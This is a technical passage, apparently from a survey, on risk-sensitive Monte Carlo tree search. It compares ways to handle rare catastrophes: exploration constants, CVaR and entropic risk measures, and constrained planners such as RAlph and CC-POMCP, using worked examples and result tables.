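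Suppose C is 10, which is about right for comparing ordinary gains. An action whose first rollout ended in a death has an average of −500,000. For its bonus to offset that, ln N would have to reach 2.5 billion, so N would have more than a billion digits. UCT will therefore never try the action again, even if the action is good and the death came from a bad random move later in the rollout.

Setting C to 500,000 causes the opposite problem. If one action averages 5 points and another averages 0, the exploration bonus remains larger than this difference until each action has had more than 10 billion visits. UCT therefore divides its rollouts almost evenly between them, much like the uniform sampling it was meant to improve on.

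Rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this problem, although it lets a program use the same constant in every game, as Soemers and colleagues do with 0.6. If the lowest return is −500,000 and the highest is 100, a gain of 5 points becomes 0.00001 on the new scale, and a constant of 0.6 is equivalent to one of about 300,000 on the old scale. A single death among the rollouts is enough to shrink all the differences between the safe actions to almost nothing.

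Rollout IW(1) avoids this problem because its rollouts ignore rewards. A UCT planner could also avoid it by searching with the raw rewards and amplifying losses only when it chooses its move, but it would then use few extra rollouts to find out how dangerous an action is.

### Methods for rare catastrophes

Kim and colleagues developed three methods for problems with rare, very large penalties, such as the penalty for a collision between aircraft. Their planners are designed to maximize average return. The large penalties are part of the original problem rather than the result of multiplying by a factor, but the search works with the same numbers either way.

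In the first experiment, a program chose between two slot machines, one paying about −30 per play and the other about −70. In one version, each machine also had a 10% chance of paying −1,000 instead. These catastrophes only narrow the gap between the machines' averages from 40 points to 36, but they raise the standard deviation of the first machine from 4 to about 291. With UCT's selection rule and an exploration constant of C = 50, which works well without catastrophes, the program chose the better machine only 60% of the time when catastrophes were possible. C = 400 worked well with catastrophes but led to too much exploration without them.

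**Adaptive UCB** keeps both constants and chooses between them before each play, based on the rewards each has brought so far. It treats those rewards as draws from a bell curve with an unknown average, samples a plausible average for each constant, and uses the constant whose sampled average is higher. Different nodes in a search tree can settle on different constants, so the program can explore widely near a danger and narrowly elsewhere. Learning which constant is better takes some extra plays.

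**Thompson sampling with a mixture** does not need the constant. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action from what the program knows so far, then plays the action with the highest draw. Kim and colleagues sort the rewards into ordinary and catastrophic ones, and the program separately estimates each group's average and share. One catastrophe then changes the estimated shares without distorting the estimate of the ordinary rewards. The programmer has to know roughly how large the catastrophe is, because the program needs a starting estimate for that group, which was −1,000 in this test. Amplified rewards make this easier than usual, because α separates the groups so widely.

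Across many versions of the two-machine problem, adaptive UCB beat both ordinary UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of settings, and the mixture did so in 78%. When only one machine could fail, a plain small constant often did slightly better.

The next test used tree search to move a rover across a grid of 7 by 5 cells, going only up or right, with mines in about a tenth of the cells. A mine explodes with a probability of at most 10%, which brings a penalty of 10,000, while the penalty for an ordinary move is between about 10 and 110. Both new methods came closest to the best possible return, especially with few rollouts. With enough rollouts, the other methods did almost as well, except for UCT with a constant of 100, which still did much worse.

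In the last test, one of five unmanned aircraft loses its GPS signal and has to be rerouted among the others. It earns 100 for each waypoint it passes, pays 0.5 per time step and loses 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. This table gives each method's return compared with the average of all six, and the further improvement from the third method, splitting:

| Method | Return against the average of the six | Further gain from splitting |
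|---|---|---|
| UCT, C = 100 | −72% | 7.5% |
| UCT, C = 10,000 | +17% | 7.6% |
| UCT, best single constant | +18% | not tested |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% | 2.5% |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16.4% |
| Thompson sampling with a mixture | +28% | 12.2% |

The choice of constant mattered far more than anything else here. Adaptive UCB also beat the best single constant, which Kim and colleagues found with an optimization program. This supports the idea that no single constant suits both the safe and the dangerous parts of a tree.

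**Splitting** increases the number of rollouts that reach a rare event. When a simulated flight came within 500 feet of another aircraft, the program made two copies of it and continued each with its own random events. It did the same at 200 feet. It then backed up the average of the copies as a single result, so the search sampled more near-collisions without overestimating their frequency. This added less than 10% to the computing time.

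The penalty in these tests was 100 times the reward for a waypoint, far below a factor of 50,000, so the noise was milder than an amplifying planner would face. Splitting also needs a measure of how close a path is to disaster. Distance works well for aircraft, but Kim and colleagues still had to try various distances and numbers of copies, and the results were sensitive to both. A planner that receives only the screen and score of an Atari game has no such measure, since the score usually doesn't change until the disaster has happened.

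## Scoring the whole distribution of returns

In a game with chance, the same action can lead to many different returns. An ordinary planner averages them, while an amplifying planner inflates every negative reward before averaging. Other planners leave the rewards unchanged, add them up in each rollout, and score the whole distribution of returns with a risk measure, a rule that depends on more than the average.

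Because these planners add up the rewards first, they no longer avoid a loss that leads to a larger gain. If opening a door loses 1 point but leads to a room with 1,000 points, the return is a guaranteed 989 with γ = 0.99, so the planner opens the door.

But a risk measure only makes a difference when the same actions can lead to different returns, so it would change nothing in the deterministic Atari games. Risk measures are useful where outcomes are uncertain, as in driving or betting.

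### CVaR and the entropic risk measure

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst given share of outcomes. If τ (tau) is that share and X is the return, then

CVaR_τ(X) = (1/τ) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to τ

where q(u) is the return that separates the worst share u of outcomes from the rest. With a finite list of outcomes, a program sorts them, starts from the worst, and averages until it has used up a probability of τ. If returns of −10, 0, 5 and 20 are equally likely, the CVaR is −10 at 25%, −5 at 50% and 3.75 at 100%, which is the ordinary average.

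The entropic risk measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βX)]

E stands for the average over outcomes, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. The logarithm turns the result back into points. As β approaches 0 the measure approaches the average, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible return. (Papers that work with costs instead of rewards drop both minus signs and look for the smallest value.)

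With either measure, adding a constant to every possible return adds the same constant to the score, so the choice of action doesn't depend on which return the designer counts as zero.

### One gamble under three rules

Suppose one action gains 10 points with probability 0.99 and loses 10 with probability 0.01, while another always gains 1 point. The first action gains 9.8 points on average, so an ordinary planner takes it.

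With amplification, the gamble is worth 9.9 − 0.1α, which falls below 1 when α exceeds 89. With CVaR, it is worth −10 if τ is 1% or less. For larger τ, the worst outcomes include some gains, and the value is 10 − 0.2/τ, which falls below 1 when τ is less than about 2.2%. With the entropic measure, the planner switches to the sure point when β reaches about 0.42.

| Rule | Setting | Value of the gamble | Choice |
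|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | α = 50 | 4.9 | gamble |
| Amplification | α = 100 | −0.1 | sure 1 |
| Amplification | α = 50,000 | −4,990.1 | sure 1 |
| CVaR | worst 25% | 9.2 | gamble |
| CVaR | worst 5% | 6 | gamble |
| CVaR | worst 2% | 0 | sure 1 |
| Entropic | β = 0.1 | 9.4 | gamble |
| Entropic | β = 0.4 | 1.4 | gamble |
| Entropic | β = 0.5 | −0.8 | sure 1 |

Amplification and CVaR can give the same value on this gamble. Let p be the probability of losing 10 points. The amplified value is 10 − (10 + 10α)p, and when p ≤ τ, the CVaR is 10 − (20/τ)p. These are equal when α = 2/τ − 1, so a factor of 89 is equivalent to using CVaR on the worst 2.2% of returns. A factor of 50,000 corresponds to the worst 0.004%.

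Amplification and CVaR differ when p is larger than τ. CVaR then stays at −10 however likely the loss becomes, so a planner that considers only the worst 1% of returns rates a 1% chance of losing 10 points the same as a certain loss of 10 points. Amplification rates the certain loss as about a hundred times worse, which is an advantage when a planner has only dangerous options left.

But the floor also limits the noise. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of the gamble's estimated value is about 1.3 points for CVaR at 5% and about 1,570 points for amplification with α = 50,000. Neither rule helps if no rollout hits the loss, which happens 37% of the time with 100 rollouts of this gamble.

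### A gamble without losses

In the earlier choice between a sure 40 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing, an amplifying planner gambles at every α.

CVaR at 25% gives the gamble a value of 0, because the worst quarter of outcomes all return 0, so the planner takes the sure 40. It makes the same choice whenever CVaR averages over less than the worst 83% of outcomes. The entropic planner takes the sure 40 once β exceeds about 0.008. Both planners are therefore risk-averse in the economist's sense, even when no outcome is a loss.

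The planner with CVaR at 25% accepted the first gamble, with its 1% chance of losing 10 points, but its caution about gains would make it choose one sure point over a 50% chance of 100. Someone who just wants to prevent accidents may prefer a rule that is cautious only about losses.

The entropic measure also depends on the unit of the rewards. A planner with β = 0.1 values the first gamble at 9.4, close to its average, and the second at only 6.9, because the returns in the second are ten times as large. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, they must divide β by 10 to keep the same choices. The settings of the other two rules, α and τ, can stay the same.

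### Why CVaR depends on the score so far

Backing up values from node to node works for the average return because the best action at a node doesn't depend on the rewards collected before it. With CVaR, the best action can depend on those earlier rewards.

Suppose a coin toss gives the player 5 points or nothing. The player then enters the same room in both cases and chooses between a sure 3 points and an even chance of 10 or nothing. The planner wants the highest CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. There are four plans, each with four equally likely totals:

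| After gaining 5 | After gaining 0 | Possible totals | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure 3 | sure 3 | 8, 8, 3, 3 | 3 |
| sure 3 | gamble | 8, 8, 10, 0 | 4 |
| gamble | sure 3 | 15, 5, 3, 3 | 3 |
| gamble | gamble | 15, 5, 10, 0 | 2.5 |

The best plan is to take the sure 3 when ahead and gamble when behind, even though the room is the same in both cases. A backup that ignores the score can't find this plan. In the room, the sure 3 has a CVaR of 3 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the planner would always take the sure 3.

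The reason is that CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − (1/τ) × E[shortfall below b]

For the best plan, the threshold b is 8. A player who already has 5 points is certain to reach 8 with the safe choice. A player with no points falls 5 short with the safe choice but only 4 short on average with the gamble. Each node must therefore store the points collected so far and the threshold. This multiplies the number of states the planner has to search, because the same position with two different scores counts as two states.

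The entropic measure avoids this because the exponential of a sum is a product. Points already collected multiply E[exp(−βX)] by the same factor for every action, so they can't change which action is best. With β = 0.1 and no discounting, the gamble in the room is worth 3.80 whatever the score so far, so the planner always gambles. Backing up that value through the coin toss gives 5.99, the same as applying the formula directly to the four totals 15, 5, 10 and 0.

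With discounting, a point at depth h counts for only γʰ points at the root, so the planner has to replace β with βγʰ at that depth. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the entropic measure is the only risk measure that splits up in this way. As β goes to 0, the entropic measure approaches the plain average.

Some planners apply CVaR at every node anyway and optimize the result. This objective, called nested CVaR, can be far more cautious than CVaR of the total return. Suppose each of two steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 10 points. The worst 10% of totals average −11, since both losses rarely happen together. Nested CVaR at 10% is −20, because it counts the full loss at each step. Over twenty such steps, the figures are about −46 and −200. Dividing a task into shorter steps can therefore make a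 nested planner more cautious, as it can when negative rewards are amplified.

### Earlier planners

*Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) applies a utility function only to complete returns, because the utility of a sum generally differs from the sum of the utilities. The planner adds the points collected since the start of the game to the points from each rollout and applies the function to the total. Each node then estimates the average utility.

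*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) uses investment bankers' pay to illustrate why the score matters. The bankers received a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their results. After a loss, only an increasingly risky strategy could still bring a bonus. The 2022 paper also adds a simpler version of the planner that explores with UCT's selection rule.

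To explore, the 2021 planner instead keeps several separate estimates of the average utility at each node. For each new result, it flips a simulated coin for each estimate and updates that estimate only if the coin lands heads. To choose an action, the program picks one estimate at random for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The estimates differ more when there is little data, so the program tries uncertain actions more often.

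In one test, the planner invested 0 to 3 euros at a time in stocks that could rise or fall, with utility 1 − exp(−r) for a return of r. After about 400 episodes it had learned to invest nothing, the best policy for that utility. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates future rewards, didn't settle on a stable policy. But this test shows little about the value of tracking the score. Applied to the total return, the utility ranks plans exactly as the entropic measure with β = 1 does, so the score so far wouldn't affect the choice.

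The score matters more in another of their tests. A player has 13 steps to catch fish or gather wood, and needs two pieces of wood to cook each fish. A player with two pieces of wood and little time left should fish, whereas one with a fish and no wood should gather wood. The 2021 planner did best, while Q-learning and another method that ignored past rewards learned almost nothing useful.

*Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner, 2022) describes a planner for automated cars that allows for inaccurate sensors and applies risk measures only at the end of the search. The planner samples possible true positions, speeds and sizes of the vehicles and builds an ordinary search tree from each sample. It then pools the results into a distribution of returns for each manoeuvre and picks a manoeuvre by CVaR or by a lower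 confidence bound, which subtracts more from the value of manoeuvres that the search has explored less.

Both rules gave considerably safer trajectories than the planner without them when the sensors were uncertain. The design leaves the search unchanged, much as amplification does with Rollout IW(1). However, each tree contributes average values, which dilute a rare crash within the tree before the program computes the CVaR. The risk measure therefore mainly guards against mistakes about where the cars are. The program also redraws any sampled starting state in which the cars have already collided, so the distribution excludes those cases.

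### Entropic risk-aware tree search

In January 2026, Santos and colleagues published a tree search that uses the node-by-node property of the entropic measure and comes with a proof that it converges. It works with costs, which are negative rewards, and looks for the lowest value. Each round has four steps:

1. At a node of depth h, the program takes the list of total costs that earlier rollouts recorded for each action and computes its entropic value with βγʰ.
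2. It subtracts an exploration bonus proportional to √(√N / n), where N is the number of visits to the node and n the number of times it chose the action there. It then follows the action with the lowest result.
3. It samples the next state and repeats this until it reaches the maximum depth.
4. It goes back up the path and adds the discounted cost from each point onwards to that action's list.

The bonus differs from UCT's, which uses the logarithm of N. Santos and colleagues report that Shah, Xie and Xu found that the original analysis of UCT wrongly treated results as independent. The larger bonus allows a valid proof.

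The estimate at the root provably approaches the best possible entropic value as the number of rollouts grows. At a single node, the average error after n visits is at most a constant times exp(2βR) / √n, where R bounds the size of the costs. Quadrupling the visits halves this bound, as in ordinary search, but the exponential term makes the bound almost useless for a very cautious planner. With R = 1, the term is about 7 for β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 25.

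Exploratory mistakes also distort this method's value estimates, as they do with the mean backup, and the exponential makes the distortion much worse. If 10,000 rollouts have no cost except for one exploratory mistake that costs 10, the mistake changes the node's value by 0.001 in an ordinary average and by 1.16 in the entropic measure with β = 1. As with UCT, the effect fades only after many rollouts.

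Santos and colleagues tested the method on three problems, running each setting 500 times. Two of the problems are small enough to solve exactly. In one, the planner chooses between a safe action with a medium cost and a risky action whose cost could be low or high. In the other, it chooses between two routes across a 5-by-3 grid, one with a lower average cost but a higher chance of ending in a pit. The search came close to the exact optimum in 18 of 19 combinations of β and exploration constant.

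The third problem is more interesting. A robot packs five grocery items into as few bags as possible without crushing fragile items or spilling liquids. The problem has about 20 billion possible states, too many to solve exactly. With 5,000 rollouts per search, accidents fell sharply as β rose:

| Planner | Accidents in 500 runs, β = 1 | Accidents in 500 runs, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic search | 40 | 7 |
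| Search that tracks the accumulated cost | 40 | 5 |

The planner in the second row is a version of the one by Hayes and his co-authors that uses exponential utility. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely (3 to 11 accidents against 2 to 9), so backing up values node by node brought no visible benefit here. It might help in longer problems, which have more possible scores, but five items are too few to tell. Setting β = 25 worked well despite its enormous error bound, so the bound is evidently far too pessimistic for this problem.

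### Distributional tree search

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, published in October, aim at nested CVaR instead. Their two planners store a distribution of returns for each action at each node. CATSO counts how many returns fall nearest to each point of a grid. PATSO keeps the returns themselves and merges the closest two when it runs out of space. Otherwise they work in the same way:

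1. For each action at a node, the program draws a plausible distribution from the stored one, varying the probabilities more when it has little data.
2. It computes the CVaR of that distribution, adds an exploration bonus of the same form as in the entropic search, and follows the action with the highest result.
3. It samples a reward and a next state, and continues from there. At a new node it plays a simple fixed policy to the end.
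4. On the way back, it adds one number to the action's distribution: the reward plus γ times the current value of the next node.
5. The value of a node is the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by how often the program has chosen each action.

After the last rollout, the planner plays the action at the root with the highest CVaR.

Each node passes up a single number instead of a distribution, which saves memory. This also reduces the problem with exploratory mistakes. A fatal move that takes up 1% of a node's visits contributes 1% of the node's value, rather than entering the parent's distribution as a separate catastrophe that could fill the whole of the worst 1%.

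Trinh and colleagues prove that the average error at the root, measured against the nested CVaR, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by τ, so the same grid can add five times as much error when τ is 5% as when it is 25%. Merging returns in PATSO adds a similar error. The proof for CATSO assumes a grid fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, where the grid expands during the search because a suitable range is hard to guess.

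They tested the planners on five problems in which the safest action differs from the one with the best average return, and compared them with UCT and two related planners that use other backups. They ran each planner 50 times per problem. The figures below come from 200 test games per run, played with the planner's recommended actions. "Worst-share return" is the CVaR of the total return, and a "disaster" is an event such as falling off a cliff or going bankrupt.

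| Problem | Share τ | Worst-share return: UCT, CATSO, PATSO | Disasters in 200 games: UCT, CATSO, PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 25% | −10.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 119.8, 0, 0 |
| Shortcut past a cliff | 5% | −14.6, 0.0, 0.0 | 8.1, 0, 0 |
| Betting | 25% | −16.0, −5.6, −13.7 | 21.1, 2.0, 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 25% | −0.13, −0.04, −0.04 | 61.7, 1.3, 0 |
| Road network | 5% | −31.7, −31.4, −28.2 | 2.8, 3.4, 0 |

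UCT's two relatives did about as badly as UCT, which is unsurprising because all three are designed to maximize the average return. The results show that a planner built for CVaR gets a better CVaR than one built for something else. Trinh and colleagues didn't include other cautious planners, such as entropic search or amplification, so the results don't show how the CVaR planners compare with them.

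In the treasure problem, the safe option gives 2 points, while going for the treasure gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, an average of 194. The planners choose the safe option, giving up 192 points on average to avoid a possible loss of 10. They would do the same when scoring any worst share of returns below 61%, and amplification would make the same choice with any factor above 33. Few people would turn down that bet, though whether the choice is wise depends on what a loss of 10 means to the person who bears it.

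In the road network, CATSO estimated its own target much more accurately than PATSO, with an error of 1.4 against 5.1, but it chose worse roads. It even had slightly more disasters than UCT. This may be because the planners aim at nested CVaR, while the table reports CVaR of the total. PATSO's result is close to −28, the total for seven stretches of the safest road, so it presumably stayed on those. Trinh and colleagues also chose τ during tuning, from 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, which is questionable because τ defines the planner's goal and should come from the user.

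### Tail-risk-safe tree search

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) uses CVaR as a limit instead of a goal. It separates rewards from costs, such as collisions, and its planner seeks the highest average reward among plans whose CVaR of total cost stays below a set limit. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that a guarantee holds with high probability, up to a small error.

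The planner, CVaR-MCTS, chooses actions by a modified UCT score:

average reward + exploration bonus − λ × (estimated CVaR of cost + margin − remaining budget)

The weight λ (lambda) starts at zero. It rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget, making the planner more cautious, and falls otherwise. Each node has its own remaining budget, which shrinks along the path as risk accumulates. Like the score in the coin-toss example, this budget shows how much more risk the planner can take.

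A variant called W-MCTS adds another margin to the estimated CVaR, proportional to 1/√N after N visits to a node. This steers the planner away from states it has rarely visited, where its estimate of the possible outcomes is least reliable.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true one exceeds it by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that each internal node has at least

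4 × ln(2/δ) / (τ²ε²)

visits, where there is one kind of cost and no step costs more than 1. For the worst 10% of outcomes and 95% confidence, that is about 1,500 visits per node for an error of 1 and 148,000 for an error of 0.1. Few searches visit nodes deep in the tree that often. Zhang and colleagues also bound the total reward lost while searching, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of rollouts, as in their account of UCT.

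They tested the planners on a grid with hazardous cells and in four simulated traffic scenes: a highway, a roundabout, an intersection and a racetrack. The highway results, averaged over 30 runs, are typical:

| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| Risk-averse tree search (comparison method) | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
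| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

W-MCTS was best on every measure in all four scenes. But the average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every planner in every scene. Planners with more reward therefore had less cost in these tests, and there was no trade-off for a risk measure to balance. A plain planner that maximized reward well would also have had low costs. The poor reward of the plain planner tested suggests that it searched badly rather than took profitable risks.

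It is also unclear whether the limit had any effect in the traffic tests. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.2 per step over 20 steps, or 4 in total. If the CVaR figures are totals, even the plain planner was far below the limit. If they are averages per step, W-MCTS exceeded the limit in all four scenes, with values of 0.236 to 0.270. The grid test gives clearer support, because both new planners brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes and plain tree search never did.

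## Limiting the chance or amount of loss

Zhang and colleagues' planner limits the worst share of costs. Other planners limit a simpler measure, either the average loss or the probability of a failure such as a crash. The user sets the limit, and the planner looks for the highest gain within it.

### The constrained problem

Let G again be the sum of the gains and L the sum of the losses, and let c be the limit. The planner has to find the policy that solves

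maximize E[G] subject to E[L] ≤ c

One way to solve this is to drop the limit and charge a price λ for each point of expected loss above it:

E[G] − λ(E[L] − c) = E[G] − λE[L] + λc

This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem. The last term is the same for every policy, so for a given λ the best policy maximizes E[G] − λE[L].

A planner with amplified losses maximizes the same objective, with α in place of λ, so a fixed α is a guess at λ. In the constrained problem, λ depends on the limit c and on the game, and should be just high enough to keep the planner within the limit. The Atari planners' α of 50,000 isn't based on any such limit.

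### What guessing misses

Suppose there are three policies. The cautious one loses and gains nothing, the middle one has an expected loss of 0.5 and an expected gain of 4, and the bold one has a loss of 1 and a gain of 10.

| α | Cautious (0, 0) | Middle (0.5, 4) | Bold (1, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | bold |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | cautious or bold |
| 15 | 0 | −3.5 | −5 | cautious |

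The middle policy beats the cautious one only if α is below 8 and the bold one only if α is above 12, so no α selects it. But a limit of 0.5 allows the middle policy and rules out the bold one, so a planner choosing among the three should pick the middle one and gain 4.

The planner can do better if it may choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin between the cautious and the bold policy gives an expected loss of 0.5 and an expected gain of 5, one point more than the middle policy for the same expected loss. With c = 0.5, the highest Lagrangian value among the three policies is 7.5 at λ = 5, 5 at λ = 10 and 7.5 at λ = 15. Each of these is an upper bound on the expected gain of any permitted policy, because the Lagrangian never lowers the value of a policy within the limit. The lowest bound is 5, so no permitted policy can gain more than the coin toss.

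At λ = 10 the cautious and the bold policy are tied, so even the right λ doesn't tell the planner how often to choose each. It needs the limit for that. (If the middle policy gained 6 instead of 4, it would beat the coin toss, and any α between 8 and 12 would select it.)

Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on what the loss is. If L is the chance of wrecking a delivery robot, and a company has thousands of robots, the coin toss wrecks as many as the middle policy and delivers more. If the middle policy means a certain loss of half a point, the coin toss replaces it with a gamble between losing nothing and losing one point, which a risk-averse person may not want. A limit on the average loss does not distinguish this gamble from the certain loss.

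### Limiting the probability of failure

To limit the probability of failure, the program sets L to 1 if the run ever reaches a failure state and to 0 otherwise, without discounting. E[L] is then that probability. A failure on step 11 counts as much as one on step 10, so the planner no longer gives up points to delay failure by a step.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) describes a learning program that maximizes a weighted combination of value and risk, adjusting the weight until it finds a good policy whose risk is below the user's threshold. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the Lagrangian to derive learning methods for limits on a probability or on CVaR, and proves that these methods converge to at least locally optimal policies.

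### A tree search with a risk limit

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) adds the limit to tree search. The motivating example, from a poster about the work, is a robot in a maze with gold worth 100 points, a penalty of 5 points per step, and a trap that destroys the robot with probability 0.2. A short path over the trap has an expected return of 62, compared with 35 for a long path around it.

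An ordinary planner takes the short path, and a planner that amplifies losses would too. The long path loses 65 points to step penalties. If the short path takes four steps, which fits the figures, it loses at most 20. Destruction also forfeits the gold, an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, but amplification applies only to negative rewards, so it doesn't multiply this loss. Counting a death as 10 lost points, as in the Atari work, would add only 0.2 × 10 = 2 expected points to the losses that the planner amplifies. The short path would then lose at most 22 points, compared with 65 on the long path, so multiplying both by 50,000 would only increase the short path's advantage. Limiting the probability of destruction to less than 0.2 rules out always taking the short path, regardless of the step penalties.

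Their planner, RAlph, combines a search like UCT with a predictor that it trains on its own games, as the Go and chess program AlphaZero does. It chooses an action as follows:

1. The program runs simulations down the tree from the current state. At each node it follows the action with the highest sum of average payoff and an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that the predictor favours.
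2. At each new leaf, the predictor estimates the payoff still to come, the probability of a later failure, and how often to try each action. If the leaf is itself a failure state, the program sets the probability to 1.
3. After the simulations, the program solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, over the whole tree. This gives the probabilities with which to take each action at each node so that the expected payoff is as high as possible and the total probability of failure stays within the limit.
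4. The planner draws an action from the probabilities at the root and plays it.
5. It works out how much risk is left for the rest of the run, keeps the part of the tree below the new state, and starts again.

Only the predictor steers the simulations in step 1 away from risk, because it learns from actions that the planner chose under the limit. The predictor also estimates the risk beyond the end of the tree, which the Atari planners did not do. In the tests, it was a table with an entry for each state, and the program moved these entries towards the average results after every batch of training runs.

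Brázdil and his co-authors give an example small enough to solve by hand. Action a pays 1 point, then destroys the agent half the time and returns it to the start otherwise. Action b pays nothing and ends the run safely. The limit on failure is 0.6. An untrained predictor puts the probability of a later failure at 0.4 from the start and, wrongly, at 0.1 after b. If the planner plays a with probability q, the estimated risk is

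q × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) + (1 − q) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.6q

This stays within 0.6 if q is at most 5/6. Since a pays more, the planner plays it five times in six.

### Keeping track of the risk already taken

Step 5 is necessary because the limit applies to the whole run. If a planner allowed a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 decisions, it could fail in 63% of runs.

Suppose the agent in the example plays a for certain and survives. Before the move, its probability of failure was 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the probability of failing later. To keep this within 0.6, r can be at most 0.2, so the planner lowers its limit from 0.6 to 0.2. Surviving a gamble doesn't give back the risk. (The printed pseudocode divides by an estimated risk where the example divides by a probability, and would give a different result.)

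For outcomes that didn't happen, RAlph uses the lowest risk that the tree allows. This optimistic estimate allows more risk after the outcome that did happen, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Brázdil and colleagues use a predictor for speed and accept that this removes any formal guarantee.

Tracking the budget is simpler when the limit is on an amount of loss and the problem is deterministic. *Beyond Hard Constraints*, a 2026 paper on programs that learn from recorded data, shows that its general rule for the budget then reduces to subtracting the cost just incurred and dividing by γ. With a budget of 5, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the next budget is 4 / 0.99, or about 4.04. The division is needed because the next step's costs were discounted in the old budget but count in full in the new one.

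### How well RAlph kept to its limits

The test problems were four mazes, the largest with about 6.5 million states, and a gambling problem in which the agent fails if it loses all its wealth. In the mazes, a move could push the robot sideways, possibly into a trap. The comparison planner, RAMCP, also solves a linear program over its tree but does not learn between runs. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs, if the planner finished within an hour.

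| Problem | Limit on failure | RAlph: payoff, failures | RAMCP: payoff, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2 × 3 | 0 | 40.0, 0% | 12.8, 0% |
| Maze, 2 × 3 | 10% | 46.8, 9.4% | 30.8, 8.2% |
| Maze, 2 × 3 | 25% | 52.4, 19.6% | 45.1, 19.3% |
| Maze, 5 × 8 | 10% | 281.7, 0.1% | 93.2, 64.9% |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 0 | 1,270, 0% | out of time |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 10% | 1,311, 6.2% | out of time |
| Gambling, 50 levels | 5% | 23.3, 3.5% | 17.8, 23.4% |

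RAlph stayed within the limit every time, though the 9.4% is too close to 10% to be sure, given its standard error of about 0.9 points. RAMCP far exceeded the limit in the 5 × 8 maze, and raising the number of simulations per decision from 100 to 500 only reduced its failures to 41%. Writing a limit into the program doesn't help if the search can't find a policy that meets it.

In the 5 × 5 maze, RAlph earned less with no limit (1,276) than with a limit of 10%, although a perfect planner would earn at least as much without the limit. RAlph trained for 821 seconds with the limit and only 26 without it. Brázdil and his co-authors also observe that a strict limit keeps the search out of much of the maze, so RAlph can find a good safe path sooner.

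A limit of zero can produce strange behaviour. In one small maze, the robot couldn't step towards the gold without some risk of sliding into a trap. With some tuning, RAlph found the only safe way to get there, which was for the robot to walk in circles until a random push moved it past the trap.

### Adjusting the price during the search

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used the Lagrangian directly, two years before RAlph. In a POMDP, or partly observed problem, the planner gets only noisy observations, so it keeps a collection of states it might be in and starts each simulation from one of them.

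Their planner, CC-POMCP, stores the average reward and the average cost of each action separately. It follows the action with the highest value of reward − λ × cost plus an exploration bonus. After each simulation it changes λ by a small multiple of

estimated cost of the best action at the root − limit

As in CVaR-MCTS, λ rises when the best action's estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. When several actions are nearly tied, CC-POMCP chooses randomly among them, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the limit. With a single limit, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state, so the planner rarely has to do this.

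Lee and colleagues also use a bound on how large λ can need to be. If some policy has an expected cost at least m below the limit, λ never has to exceed

(highest reward − lowest reward) / (m(1 − γ))

For rewards between 0 and 5 per step, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, that comes to 5,000, a tenth of the factor in the Atari planners.

One of the tests used Pong, from the same Atari software. The planner received a penalty for moving its paddle away from the centre, as if a human expert had advised it to stay there.

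| Limit on discounted cost | Measured cost | Average score, planner to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no real limit) | 133.0 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

The planner could follow the advice quite strictly while losing almost no points, as long as the limit was 50 or higher. Below 50 it played far worse, and at 20 it also broke the limit. A user who had to pick λ in advance could not have known where play would start to fail.

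### Storing the whole trade-off

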